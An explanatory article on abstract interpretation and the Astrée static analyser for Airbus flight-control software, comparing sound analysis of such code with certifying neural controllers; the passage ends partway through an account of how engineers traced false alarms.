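# What abstract interpretation of flight-control software teaches about certifying neural controllers

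## What do a sound static analyser and a neural controller do?

Abstract interpretation is a mathematical theory for proving facts about every possible run of a program without running it. Patrick and Radhia Cousot founded it in Grenoble in the 1970s. Its main practical use is in static analysers, which read a program's source code and compute limits on the values its variables can hold at each point. The avionics industry uses one of them, Astrée, to show that safety-critical C code never divides by zero, overflows or reads outside an array.

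A neural controller is a trained network that takes in measurements of a physical system and outputs the next command, a job that such code has traditionally done. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) lists aerial navigation, autonomous vehicles and legged robots among its uses. The arithmetic inside a network is simple, and an analyser can treat it much like any other program. The network differs from traditional code in where its numbers come from and in what there is to prove about it.

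### All runs at once

A small program, adapted from Miné (2017), in *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation*, divides a number by its own absolute value:

```
1   x := any whole number from -10 to 10
2   if x = 0 then z := 0
3   else
4       y := x
5       if y < 0 then y := -y
6       z := x / y
```

The program has 21 possible runs, one for each starting value. Its concrete semantics is the exact mathematical description of all these runs. A reader could write them out and see that y always lies between 1 and 10 when line 6 divides by it. With two 32-bit inputs, there would be about 18 billion billion pairs of starting values, too many to list.

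An interval analysis replaces the list with a lower and an upper bound for each variable and updates these bounds line by line. After line 1, x is in [-10, 10]. In the "else" branch x cannot be 0, but an interval cannot leave out a value in its middle, so x stays in [-10, 10] and line 4 gives y the same range. Line 5 turns the negative part of this range, [-10, -1], into [1, 10]. The rest is [0, 10], and the smallest interval containing both is [0, 10]. At line 6 the divisor's interval contains 0, so the analyser reports a possible division by zero.

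No run can produce that error, so the report is a false alarm. The interval [0, 10] is an over-approximation because it contains every value that y takes, plus one that y never takes. Intervals are one example of an abstract domain, the family of sets an analyser computes with. Miné removes this alarm by running a second analysis backwards from the supposed error. If y were 0 at line 6, x would have been 0 when the program entered the "else" branch, and the test on line 2 rules that out.

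Let P be the set of states the program can reach, A the set the analyser computes, and S the set of safe states. A sound analyser guarantees that P ⊆ A. If it also finds that A ⊆ S, then P ⊆ S, which proves that no run of the program leaves S. If A contains states outside S, the result is inconclusive, because either the program has a fault or A is too coarse.

Designers get this guarantee one operation at a time. Write γ(a) for the set of real states that an abstract element a stands for, F for the exact effect of a statement on a set of states, and F♯ for the analyser's version of it. The soundness condition, which Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2007), in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, state for every kind of statement in their analyser, is

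F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F♯(a)).

The condition means that when the real statement runs on any state that *a* covers, the result lies inside what the analyser computed. If two statements each satisfy the condition, so does one followed by the other. The designer therefore proves the condition once for each operation, and it holds for every program built from those operations.

The guarantee is only as good as the concrete semantics behind it. Urban and Miné (2021) point out in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that for a C analyser this semantics is a formal reading of the language standard, and that some tools are sound only for an idealised version in which computers calculate with exact real numbers. The analysis also needs a safe set S. For run-time errors, Blanchet and colleagues extract the conditions automatically from the source code, so nobody has to write a formal specification.

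### How correct steps add up to a loose answer

The false alarm above arose because an interval cannot have a hole in it. A more common loss occurs when a variable appears twice in one calculation. Blanchet and colleagues give the assignment

X := X − 0.2 \* X, with X somewhere in [0, 1].

When X lies in [0, 1], interval arithmetic evaluates X − 0.2 \* X by first multiplying 0.2 by [0, 1] to get [0, 0.2]. It then subtracts that interval from [0, 1]. The lower bound is the smallest left-hand value minus the largest right-hand value, and the upper bound is the largest left-hand value minus the smallest right-hand value. The result is [0 − 0.2, 1 − 0], or [-0.2, 1]. The true range is [0, 0.8], because reaching -0.2 would require X to be 0 on the left of the minus sign and 1 on the right.

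Each operation was exact on its own, but combining them lost precision because nothing recorded that [0, 0.2] and [0, 1] come from the same X. Blanchet and colleagues' analyser avoids this by simplifying the expression to 0.8 \* X before evaluating it. It then gets [0, 0.8] and adds a margin for floating-point rounding. Other abstract domains store relations between variables directly. Polyhedra, for instance, can represent any set of linear inequalities, but they require much more computation than intervals.

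### Why false alarms cannot disappear altogether

Better domains remove false alarms, but no single analyser can avoid them on all programs. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to every property of program behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For example, if we add a division by zero to the end of a program that never divides, the new program commits the error exactly when the original halts, so a perfect detector of division by zero would also decide halting.

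Anyone who builds a verification tool must therefore give something up. Miné, following a classification by the Cousots, names three possibilities:

- Full automation. Proof assistants such as Coq can handle very demanding properties, but a person has to guide the proof.
- Generality. Model checkers explore restricted kinds of system, classically finite ones, and often somebody must first extract a simplified model by hand.
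- Completeness, the assurance of eventually getting either a proof or a real violation. Static analysers based on abstract interpretation give this up. They run on the original source code without help and they always finish, but they sometimes fail to prove a true property.

Soundness is not on the list. Patrick Cousot remarks on his web page *Abstract Interpretation* that it is easy to design unsound tools that may never terminate, and much harder to design sound ones that terminate. Rice's theorem rules out one perfect tool for all programs, but it leaves a gap that matters in practice. Blanchet and colleagues note that for any finite class of programs, some abstract domain gives full precision.

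### Loops and widening

Halting is only in doubt because programs contain loops, and an analyser also does most of its work on them. An example from Miné sets A and B to 0 and then, as long as A < 100, adds 1 to both. For each variable, the analyser needs one interval containing every value the variable can have at the head of the loop, the point just before the test. It starts with the values on entry, computes how the test and the body change them, joins the result with the previous intervals, and repeats. When a pass adds nothing new, the analyser has reached a fixpoint and can stop.

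| Pass | A, plain iteration | B, plain iteration | A, with widening | B, with widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| 2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, +∞) | [0, +∞) |
| 3 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | no change: stop | no change: stop |
| 101 | [0, 100] | [0, 100] | | |
| 103 | [0, 100] | [0, 102] | | |

Plain iteration takes 101 passes to find stable bounds for A. It never finds them for B, because the loop contains no test on B and the upper bound keeps rising. Widening is a crude fix. In its simplest form, it compares each bound with its value from the previous pass and sets any changed bound to infinity. Each variable has only two bounds and each can jump only once, so the process must end.

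The result is still sound, by induction. The variables' values lie inside the final intervals when the loop starts, and if they are inside before a pass through the loop body, they are inside after it. They therefore stay inside however many times the loop runs.

Widening usually overshoots, but some of the lost precision is easy to recover. One further pass without widening uses the test A < 100, which limits A to 99 inside the body and so to 100 after the addition. This brings A back to [0, 100], and since the loop ends only when A is at least 100, the analyser concludes that A is exactly 100 afterwards. A controlled version of this second phase is called narrowing. B stays at [0, +∞), although it is also 100 at the end of every run. In C, where integers have a largest value, the analyser would report a possible overflow of B, which would be a false alarm. B is bounded only because it always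 equals A, and intervals do not record that, just as they did not record that the two X's were the same.

Control software is built around this sort of endless loop. The programs that Blanchet and colleagues analysed read their inputs, compute outputs and stored values, write the outputs, wait for the next clock tick and start again. Cousot (2024) writes in *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation* that the body of such a loop typically has millions of lines.

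The theory also began with the problem of loops. Cousot recounts that Radhia Cousot attended a summer school in 1973 where Edsger Dijkstra proved programs correct by inventing invariants, statements that hold each time execution passes a given point. She wanted to calculate the invariants instead, beginning with intervals, which she knew from numerical analysis. The calculation never ended on loops until the two of them thought of widening, which pushes unstable bounds to infinity. Earlier authors had analysed programs in related ways, but none had widening, so none could handle intervals. A 126-page French report had no impact, by Cousot's account. The Cousots published the method at a conference in 1976, and the field usually cites their 1977 paper on a "unified lattice model" for program analysis as its foundation.

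### A network as a program

A feed-forward neural network is a very simple program by comparison, made up of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. If the vector h holds the outputs of one layer, the next hidden layer computes ReLU(Wh + b), where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants. The last layer often omits the ReLU.

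Interval analysis applies directly to a neural network. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses ReLU(2x − 1) + 3 as a toy network. For x in [0, 1], the weighted sum lies in [-1, 1], the ReLU cuts this to [0, 1], and the output lies in [3, 4]. These bounds are exact because x occurs only once. In a real network, every input feeds many neurons whose outputs are combined later, so interval analysis loses precision throughout, as it does with X − 0.2 \* X.

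Rice's theorem, however, is not an obstacle for the network alone. The network has no loop, and each of its n ReLUs either passes its input on or outputs 0. Fixing one of these cases for every neuron leaves a linear problem, so checking all 2ⁿ combinations will settle any linear question about the output, at least in exact arithmetic. Urban and Miné note that the problem is NP-complete, so the obstacle is computing time.

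The weights come from training. Engineers collect data or build a simulator, choose the number and size of the layers, and run an optimisation procedure that adjusts the weights in many small steps until the outputs score well on the examples or simulated tasks. Then they freeze the weights and deploy the network. Urban and Miné stress two contrasts with conventional critical software. Training is highly non-deterministic, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that developers be able to trace each piece of code to its origin. A trained model also offers only probabilistic assurance, tied to the training data. The flight-type programs of Blanchet and colleagues came from a code generator that worked from block diagrams drawn by control engineers, whereas a network's weights are not derived from any such diagram.

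Once the network controls something, the loop is back. In the usual arrangement the controller reads the state of the system at fixed instants, computes a command, and holds it constant until the next instant; *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) calls this by its standard engineering name, zero-order hold. If xₜ is the state at step t, π the network and f the physics over one sampling period, then

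xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)).

In a closed loop, each command changes the state, and the new state determines the next command. An early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, works this way. Its networks take in the speed and course of the aircraft and of any nearby intruder and output a navigation advisory, which affects their next inputs.

### Three meanings of "certified"

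Suppose a vehicle is x metres to the right of a centre line, the network commands a sideways move of π(x) = −ReLU(0.2x) metres in each period, and the vehicle moves by exactly that amount. For x in [0, 1], the closed loop then carries out the assignment X := X − 0.2 \* X in each period.

"Certified" can mean that a bound on the network's output has been proven. Here, the command lies in [-0.2, 0] for every x in [0, 1]. Li and colleagues use "certified bounds" in this sense, and Akinwande and colleagues describe such work as certifying the network in isolation. The bound is a theorem about π and contains no information about the vehicle. If the vehicle moved ten times as far as commanded, the same network with the same bound would take it from one metre right of the line to one metre left and leave it there.

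Safety of the closed loop is a stronger claim. Akinwande and colleagues define it by two conditions over a fixed number of steps T. From every permitted starting state, the system must reach a goal set at some step, and it must not enter an unsafe set at any step. The claim covers the network together with a model of the physics, a stated range of disturbances and the horizon T, and it no longer applies if the real system falls outside any of these. In the example, if everything left of the line is unsafe, the vehicle never gets there, because its next position, 0.8x, is not negative when x is not. But an analyst who adds the certified command range [-0.2, 0] to the position range [0, 1] obtains [-0.2, 1], which overlaps the unsafe side, so the proof fails even though the system is safe and the network's bound is correct and as tight as possible.

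In aviation, certification has an older meaning, the approval of a product by a public authority. Urban and Miné explain that avionics software needs such approval and must follow the international standard DO-178, which describes how developers must verify the software. Developers traditionally relied on massive test campaigns and human reviews, which made up more than half of the total development cost. The current revision, DO-178C, lets them use sound formal methods to provide part of the evidence. But a proof about source code counts as evidence about the onboard program only if the compilation has also been certified.

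## How did an analyser become both precise and fast on flight-control code?

Airbus turned to abstract interpretation because testing was becoming too expensive. *ASTRÉE*, a lecture by Mauborgne, one of the analyser's designers, begins in 2001, when the company was planning a large new aircraft with much more control software than before. Airbus had no formal specifications to check the code against. It could not hire experts to guide theorem provers, and it lacked the resources to investigate many false alarms.

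That last condition ruled out the general-purpose static analysers of the time. Blanchet and colleagues write that such tools typically leave 5 to 15% of run-time checks unsettled. This is acceptable in a compiler, which keeps those checks in the program. They estimate that in verification, a 5% false-alarm rate on a few hundred thousand lines of code would require several person-years of manual proof.

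Patrick Cousot proposed specialising the analyser, since Airbus needed a good tool for only one kind of program. A team at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris started in late 2001 with 10,000 lines of avionics code. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues report in *Design and Implementation of a Special-Purpose Static Program Analyzer* that their prototype analysed this code in under a minute without a false alarm. On a full-size program of 132,000 lines, the prototype raised 1,200 false alarms. The team's effort to remove them led to the analyser it presented in June 2003, which became Astrée.

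### One family of programs

The code generator turns each block of the control engineers' diagrams into C by pasting in a short piece of code called a macro. *Why does ASTRÉE scale up?* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, 2009) reports only a few dozen different macros, most under ten lines long, scattered through long sequences of code. The programs use no recursion and never request new memory while running, so the analyser can list every variable in advance. It can also analyse each function call separately, as if the function's body were written at that point, using the values of that call.

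Other features also made this family of programs hard to analyse. The number of global variables grows in proportion to the length of the code, and the main loop connects nearly all of them, so the analyser cannot split the program into parts and analyse each separately. The generator also produces idioms that few people would write. For example, the generated code carries out one test, stores the result in a Boolean variable, does something else, carries out a second test and then retrieves the first result, where a programmer would combine both conditions in one test. In their account of the prototype, Blanchet and colleagues admit that they were somewhat pessimistic when they first read the code, up to 80% of which was numerical computation that made no sense to a newcomer.

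To improve the analyser, its designers needed alarms that they could assume were false, so they chose a program from the family that had run for ten years without a run-time error. Ten years of service do not prove that an error is impossible, but the designers used the assumption only to look for faults in the analyser rather than in the program. The final proof does not depend on it, because no sound refinement could have removed a real alarm.

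In each round of refinement, the designers ran the analyser, picked some of the alarms, and worked backwards through the program by hand to find where the bounds had become too loose. Sometimes the existing domains could express the missing fact, but a crude operation or widening had lost it, so the designers rewrote that operation. When no existing domain could express the fact, they had to invent a new domain. Blanchet and colleagues found that one refinement typically removed a few dozen alarms, and sometimes hundreds, because a loose bound makes everything computed from it less precise and the same macros recur in the program.

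### Making intervals fast enough

The interval domain needs the least computation of any in the analyser, but even it was too slow at first. At every "if", the analyser analyses both branches and joins the results one variable at a time, so a join over n variables takes n steps. Since the number of variables and the number of tests both grow with the length of the code, a program ten times as long takes a hundred times as long to analyse.

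Most of this work is unnecessary, because a branch usually changes only a few variables. The designers therefore replaced arrays of intervals with balanced search trees. After a test, the trees for the two branches share all their unchanged parts in memory, and the join skips those parts. If r variables have changed, the join takes about r × log n steps instead of about n. On a 10,000-line example, this made the whole analysis seven times faster. To save memory, the analyser follows the program's flow as an interpreter would, storing one state for the current point and one for each enclosing loop or test, instead of one for every line.

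### Facts that intervals cannot express

Many of the early false alarms came from counters. Suppose a program adds 1 to a counter whenever a sensor reports an event. Interval analysis finds no upper limit and reports a possible overflow. But the program counts at most one event per clock tick and runs for a limited time. The *clocked domain* uses these facts by storing intervals for v, v − clock and v + clock for each variable v, where "clock" is a hidden count of the ticks so far. If v is the counter, it starts at 0 and never rises faster than the clock, so v − clock is never above 0. If the user states a maximum operating time, the clock has an upper bound and so does v.

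In *Varieties of Static Analyzers*, Cousot, Cousot and colleagues run a later version of Astrée on a small program of this kind, which measures how long an input has stayed on. With a limit of 3.6 million ticks, or ten hours at 10 milliseconds per tick, Astrée bounds the counter by 3,600,001. Without a limit, an overflow alarm would be justified, because an ordinary 32-bit counter would overflow after about 248 days at this rate.

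Other proofs need a relation between two program variables. Blanchet and colleagues give this fragment:

```
R := X - Z
L := X
if R > V then L := Z + V
```

In this rate limiter, X is the requested value, Z the previous output, V the largest permitted rise and L the new output. X lies in [-100, 100], V lies in [0, 16], and Z starts at 0. The output can never exceed 100, because the program uses Z + V only when that is less than X. Interval analysis can't establish this limit and instead allows L to be 16 more than the largest Z. Since L becomes the next Z, the computed bound rises by 16 in every cycle until widening replaces it with infinity.

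The *octagon domain* stores constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c, where x and y are variables and c is a constant. In two dimensions, these constraints outline a shape with at most eight sides. Here the analyser can reason as follows, leaving rounding aside:

- R + Z equals X, so R + Z ≤ 100.
- Inside the "if", R is greater than V and V is at least 0, so R > 0 and therefore Z < 100.
- L − Z equals V, so L − Z ≤ 16 and therefore L < 116.

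This bound does not depend on the previous value of Z, so it no longer rises from cycle to cycle. It is looser than the true limit of 100, because the exact relation Z + V < X involves three variables and an octagon cannot express it, but 116 is still low enough to rule out an overflow. The octagon domain also handles the loop in which A and B rise together to 100, because it can represent A − B = 0.

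Polyhedra would have given the exact answer, but the time and memory they need can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Octagons need time proportional to the cube of that number and memory proportional to its square. Polyhedra also had no sound support for floating-point arithmetic when the team was choosing.

Generated code stores test results in Boolean variables, which called for another kind of relation. A program may set B to the truth value of "X = 0" and later compute 1 / X only if B is false. If X is an unsigned integer, the division is safe, but an interval analysis raises a false alarm because it does not track the connection between B and X. Astrée tracks it with a *decision tree*, which has a branch for each value of B and a separate set of intervals at the end of each branch. On the branch where B is false, the interval for X starts at 1, so the alarm disappears.

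The team also improved how the analyser evaluates single expressions. The simplification of X − 0.2 \* X to 0.8 \* X is one case of a general method, *linearisation*, which rewrites each expression as a sum of variables with interval coefficients. If an expression multiplies two variables, the method replaces one of them by its interval. The later symbolic domain does the same across several statements. Cousot and colleagues (2009) describe code that computes X := (1 − T) \* B and, much later, Y := A \* T + X. The analyser can infer little from either line alone, but substituting the first expression into the second gives A \* T + (1 − T) \* B, which always lies between A and B if T is between 0 and 1. By default, the analyser follows such substitutions to a depth of 20.

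None of these domains could handle digital filters, which smooth a signal by mixing each new input with earlier outputs, so the team wrote a domain for them based on ellipses.

### Finding bounds that hold

Simple widening sends every rising bound straight to infinity. Blanchet and colleagues gave the analyser a list of intermediate values, called thresholds. When a bound rises, the analyser moves it up to the next threshold and tests whether the loop stays within it.

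If a program repeats the assignment X := 0.9 \* X + 0.2 forever, starting from X = 0, the values approach 2 without reaching it. An analyser that uses the powers of ten as thresholds finds an upper bound of 0.2 after one pass and raises it to 1, the next threshold. The second pass gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 = 1.1, so the analyser raises the bound to 10. The third gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.2 = 9.2, which is below 10, and this proves that X always stays in [0, 10].

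The method works for any assignment X := αX + β with 0 ≤ α < 1. The bound |X| ≤ M always holds if M is at least as large as both the absolute starting value and |β| / (1 − α). The analyser only needs one threshold above the smallest such M, so it does not have to calculate that number, which may be difficult when α and β depend on complicated conditions. The designers used a geometric series of thresholds. The spacing hardly mattered at first, but they later had to narrow it to remove some of the last false alarms.

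Thresholds can still fail when two variables depend on each other. In an example by Cousot and colleagues, a loop either sets X := Y + 2 or leaves X alone, and then always sets Y := 0.99 \* X + 3. X never actually exceeds 500, and Y never exceeds 498. But suppose the analyser has raised the bound on Y to 1,000. X can then reach 1,002, so widening raises its bound to 10,000. Y can now reach 9,903, so its bound also rises to 10,000, which in turn pushes the bound on X to 100,000. The two bounds keep raising each other in this way until they reach infinity.

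A short delay in widening solves the problem. If the analyser leaves X at 1,002 for one pass, Y reaches only 994.98, which is within its bound of 1,000, and both variables are stable. The 2003 analyser therefore skipped widening on any pass in which some variable had just become stable, with an extra rule to ensure that the analysis would end. On larger programs some variable became stable on practically every pass, so widening almost never happened except through the extra rule. The team replaced this scheme with a separate countdown for each bound, which gives the bound a few passes to settle before the analyser widens it.

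### Keeping cases apart

Flight-control programs often compute a function by looking up values in a table. *Varieties of Static Analyzers* gives an example in which x lies in [-30, 30]. A short loop finds the segment i containing x, and the program then computes r = (x − t[i]) \* c[i] + d[i], where t[i], c[i] and d[i] are the stored starting point, slope and offset of that segment.

| Input x | Segment i | Start t | Slope c | Offset d | Result r |
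|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below -10 | 0 | -10 | 0 | -20 | -20 |
| -10 to 0 | 1 | -10 | 2 | -20 | -20 to 0 |
| 0 to 10 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 to 20 |
| 10 and above | 3 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The result is always between -20 and 20. An ordinary analysis merges the four cases at the end of the loop and so loses the relation between x and i. It then combines any slope in [0, 2] with any distance in [-40, 40] and any offset in [-20, 20], which gives [-100, 100].

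With *trace partitioning*, the analyser carries the four cases separately through the formula for r and merges them afterwards, which gives [-20, 20]. Every "if" treated this way doubles the number of states the analyser has to carry, so the designers used the technique only in a few selected functions and merged all cases when each function returned. In 2003 the user chose these functions, but later versions of Astrée choose where to apply the technique automatically.

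The same idea helps with start-up code. These programs initialise many variables during the first pass through the main loop, so the analyser treats that pass separately from later passes.

Trace partitioning and decision trees both distinguish cases, but trace partitioning duplicates the whole program state, so the analyser can use it only briefly. A decision tree splits the information about only a few variables, so the analyser can keep it over a long stretch of code.

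### Small packs of variables

Even octagons needed far too much computation to cover the whole program. The work grows with the cube of the number of variables, so 10,000 variables would take on the order of a million million steps, again and again. The designers instead used many small octagons, each for a *pack* of variables that the program uses together. Before the analysis starts, the tool goes through the source code block by block, where a block is the text between a pair of curly brackets, and groups the variables in each block's linear assignments and tests into one pack.

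On the large program, this produced 2,600 octagons averaging four variables each. As a rough comparison, 2,600 × 4³ is about 166,000. Blanchet and colleagues also tried larger packs, with variables from neighbouring levels of nested blocks, and found no gain in precision.

The analyser records which octagon packs improve any result, and only 400 of the 2,600 did. Running the analysis again with only those 400 cut the time from 1 hour 40 minutes to 40 minutes and the memory from 550 to 150 megabytes. The list of useful packs is safe to reuse after the program changes, because a missing pack can cause a false alarm but cannot hide an error. The team routinely ran the full analysis at night and used the resulting list the next day.

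Decision trees needed tighter control because each additional Boolean variable can double a tree's size. An early rule for forming packs allowed at most four Booleans per pack and removed dozens of false alarms. A more generous rule removed more, but it produced packs of up to 36 Booleans, enough for 69 billion branches. The designers kept the generous rule and capped each pack at three Booleans, or eight branches, which made the analysis both fast and precise.

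Any such packing rule will miss some relations. In a toy program from Cousot and colleagues' comparison of analysers, x counts down from 100 and the loop runs while b is true, where b records whether x is positive. Astrée reports a possible overflow of x because its packing rule does not put b and x in the same pack. Adding one line that names the two variables as a pack removes the alarm.

### From 1,200 alarms to 11

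Together, these refinements cut the number of alarms on the 132,000-line program from 1,200 to 11, and to 3 on some versions. The program had about 10,000 global and static variables, or over 21,000 when the analyser counted array elements separately. The analysis ran on an ordinary PC with one gigabyte of memory.

The team also saved the invariant that the analyser had found for the main loop. It filled a text file of 4.5 megabytes.

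| Kind of fact in the main loop invariant | Number |
|---|---|
| Range of a Boolean variable | 6,900 |
| Range of another variable | 9,600 |
| Relation between a variable and the clock | 25,400 |
| Bounds on a sum x + y | 19,100 |
| Bounds on a difference x − y | 19,200 |
| Decision trees | 100 |
| Ellipse constraints for filters | 1,900 |

These facts contain more than 16,000 different floating-point constants. At most 550 of them appear in the program itself, so the analyser had to find the rest. Blanchet and colleagues cite this against methods in which a person lists the relevant facts in advance and the tool only checks them. They concede that some of the facts may be superfluous but say it is hard to know which.

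The last alarms disappeared within months. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* reports that in November 2003 Astrée proved the absence of run-time errors in the Airbus A340's 132,000-line primary flight-control software. The analysis took 1 hour 20 minutes and used 300 megabytes of memory.

### Why it worked on this code

Packing succeeded because the proof needed only relations among a few variables at a time, even though nearly every variable eventually influences every other through the main loop. Cousot and colleagues reported in 2009 that no variable appeared in more than three octagon packs and that pack size stayed constant as programs grew. The computation needed for the octagons was therefore proportional to the length of the code. This sparse structure among variables is a property of the programs that a fully connected neural network lacks.

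Inventing new domains was worth the effort because the same idioms recur. The designers studied a few typical filters by hand, worked out what kind of fact would bound them, and wrote a domain that finds such facts automatically. The analyser then applied the domain throughout the program, including parts that nobody had inspected.

There is no reason to expect such precision on programs outside the family. Cousot and colleagues show this with a program that divides by x only if 7y² − 1 = x². No whole numbers satisfy this equation, because a square never leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7, so the program never reaches the division. Astrée has no domain for number theory and reports a possible division by zero. One can easily write any number of similar programs.

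Somebody also had to understand why the code was safe. The argument about counters depends on the maximum operating time, which appears nowhere in the code. Other researchers were working on tools that refine themselves automatically. After a false alarm, such a tool adds just enough detail to exclude that case and tries again. Cousot and colleagues describe how SLAM, a tool of this type, handles a loop that adds 1 to both x and y about two billion times. It excludes one false case after another without finding the general relation between x and y, which the octagon domain can express from the start. This is a toy example chosen by the builders of a competing tool, so it is weak evidence of how often the problem arises in practice. But the team had met the same difficulty in its own work. In their 2002 account of the prototype, Blanchet and colleagues seriously doubted that anyone could fully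 automate the step from individual false alarms to a new kind of abstraction.

### Larger aircraft and concurrent programs

In January 2004, the team began extending Astrée to analyse the software of the Airbus A380, which was still in development. The code had 700,000 lines and 30,000 global variables, and it used features of C that the A340 code had avoided, such as unions, which allow a program to read the same memory as different types of data. The team added a more detailed model of memory. Mauborgne reports that the analysis took six hours and produced no false alarms. Airbus was using the tool by the end of 2004, a few months before the aircraft's first flight.

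By 2009 Astrée had analysed programs of up to a million lines. Its running time grew roughly in proportion to the size of the code and to the number of passes through the main loop. It combined dozens of abstract domains, and on the family of programs it was designed for, it raised fewer than one alarm per 5,000 lines before anyone adjusted its settings. Cousot and colleagues estimated that it took a team of four or five people about seven years to develop.

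All of this software runs as one sequence of steps. Other aircraft software has several tasks, or threads, that run concurrently and communicate through shared memory. The operating system can switch between threads at almost any point, so a sound analysis has to allow for every possible order of execution. Because there are too many orders to list, Miné's *AstréeA* describes an extension of Astrée that analyses each thread separately. The extension records the values that each thread may write to each shared variable, then assumes that other threads may read any of these values at any time.

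Miné targeted a family of avionics programs with about a dozen threads and more than 1.5 million lines. The first version of AstréeA stored a plain interval for each shared variable. It finished in a few tens of hours and raised a few tens of thousands of alarms. Miné then specialised the analyser, the approach that had worked for Astrée. He added relations between shared variables, domains for programming patterns absent from the earlier code, and information about the scheduler, which on these systems runs one thread at a time, strictly by priority. This removed most of the false alarms, but about a decade after the A340 proof, around a thousand alarms remained. That is still far from a proof, and Miné calls the work unfinished.

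Airbus maintains its aircraft for more than twenty years and needed a supplier that would support Astrée for as long. In 2008 the developers decided to sell the rights to AbsInt, a company in Saarbrücken, which has offered the tool commercially since December 2009. Its use has since spread beyond aviation. AbsInt's *Fast and sound static analysis* reports that Bosch Automotive Steering replaced its older tools with Astrée in 2018, and that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found in 2020 that Astrée met its criteria for sound analysis. AbsInt introduced a test version of C++ analysis in *Astrée and RuleChecker release 19.04*. Its *Astrée for C/C++* (2025) lists data races, in which threads access the same memory without proper coordination, among the defects the tool reports.

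Astrée also apparently no longer fixes every pack before the analysis begins, since AbsInt's *Astrée and RuleChecker release 25.04* announces better precision for "dynamic octagon packs" in loops. Cousot and colleagues suggested something similar in 2009, with the analyser creating new packs whenever its other domains needed a missing relation.

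## How did Airbus engineers get false alarms down to zero?

The team that built Astrée removed false alarms by changing the analyser. Engineers who use the finished tool can't do that, so they have to deal with the alarms it raises on a program its designers never saw. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* (2007), Souyris and Delmas describe how this went at Airbus, where they worked, on a control program of about 200,000 lines. Their companion paper, *Astrée: from Research to Industry* (2007), covers the same case in more detail.

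### Why every alarm needs an answer

Airbus used Astrée to prove that run-time errors cannot occur, so any unexplained alarm leaves a gap in the proof. In principle, engineers can complete the proof by hand by showing that every alarm is false. But an alarm message doesn't directly show whether the alarm is true, so an engineer has to read the program backwards from the suspect operation and decide whether any real run could cause the error. Souyris and Delmas call this work error-prone and time-consuming.

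Blanchet and colleagues based their estimate of several person-years of checking on a false-alarm rate of 5%. Cousot and colleagues calculate that even a 1% rate on a million-line program would leave 10,000 potential errors to check by hand. They add that many analysers avoid this work by deliberately leaving some errors unreported, so these analysers cannot be used to prove that a program has no errors.

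Alarms can also hide other alarms. Souyris and Delmas give two lines of C in which X is a whole number between 0 and 10:

```
Y = 1/X;
Z = 1/X;
```

Astrée warns about the first line only. The C standard does not define what a program does after dividing by zero, so Astrée continues only with the runs in which X was not 0. By the second line X lies in [1, 10], so Astrée raises no alarm for the division there.

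In that example both errors have the same cause, so an engineer who fixes one also fixes the other. The companion paper has a nastier case, in which i lies between 0 and 10:

```
int t[4];
int x = 1;
int y;
t[i] = 0;
y = 1/x;
```

The array t has four elements, numbered 0 to 3. Astrée reports that the fourth line may write outside the array, then continues the analysis assuming that i is in [0, 3]. Under that assumption x is still 1, so the last line looks safe. In a real run with a larger i, the fourth line writes a 0 somewhere else in memory. If that 0 overwrites x, the last line divides by zero. An engineer who dismissed the first alarm as harmless would get no warning of the division by zero.

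When an alarm is false, the runs that the analyser drops do not exist, so dropping them hides no errors. Cousot and colleagues also explain that Astrée drops runs only after errors with unpredictable effects. After an integer overflow, for instance, it continues with every value that the result could have, so later errors still show up. Astrée can therefore miss later errors only when an alarm about an unpredictable error is true, but nobody knows which alarms those are before investigating them.

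### From an alarm to its cause

Before the first run, the engineers had to describe everything outside the C code. They rewrote some assembly-language functions in C and removed others. They gave a range for each hardware input, limited the program to 3.6 million clock ticks, and specified that sines and cosines lie between -1 and 1. Astrée then analyzed the complete program in about six hours on a PC and produced 467 alarms.

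Each alarm message gives the place in the code, the range Astrée computed, and the chain of function calls and loop passes leading there. One of the 467 alarms concerned a subtraction on line 781 of a file. Its result might exceed the largest single-precision number, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, from the fourth pass through the main loop onwards. The line was an unreadable macro expansion, so the engineers went back to the original source and found the macro, SYNC.

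The next step is to trace the ranges backwards. Astrée can save its invariant for the main loop, which includes a range for every global variable. Since the program came from block diagrams, an engineer can write these ranges on the arrows of the diagram and move upstream from the alarm until a range grows abruptly for no apparent reason. In this case the data passed through SYNC twice:

| Point in the data flow | Range computed by Astrée |
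|---|---|
| Input of the first SYNC | -4,967 to 6,738 |
| Output of the first SYNC, which feeds the second | -1,000,000 to 1,418,510 |
| Output of the second SYNC | all single-precision numbers |

The SYNC macro switches its output from one signal to another without a sudden jump. When the selector changes, it stores the gap between the new signal and the current output and shrinks it to zero over 17 clock ticks. This task doesn't require multiplying a signal by 200, so the engineers suspected the analysis was wrong.

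To test such a suspicion, the engineers copy the suspect code into a small program, declare its inputs with the ranges that Astrée computed for the full program, and analyse this reduced example alone. This takes far less than six hours, so they can try different settings, add directives, or change the example. With SYNC, they found that widening the input range widened the output range by a larger factor.

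A reduced example provides evidence about an alarm, but it is not conclusive. An alarm from the full program may not appear in the reduced one, because looser inputs do not always make Astrée's results looser. Souyris and Delmas say this hardly ever happens, but when it does, it suggests that the alarm is false or that the engineer left out relevant code.

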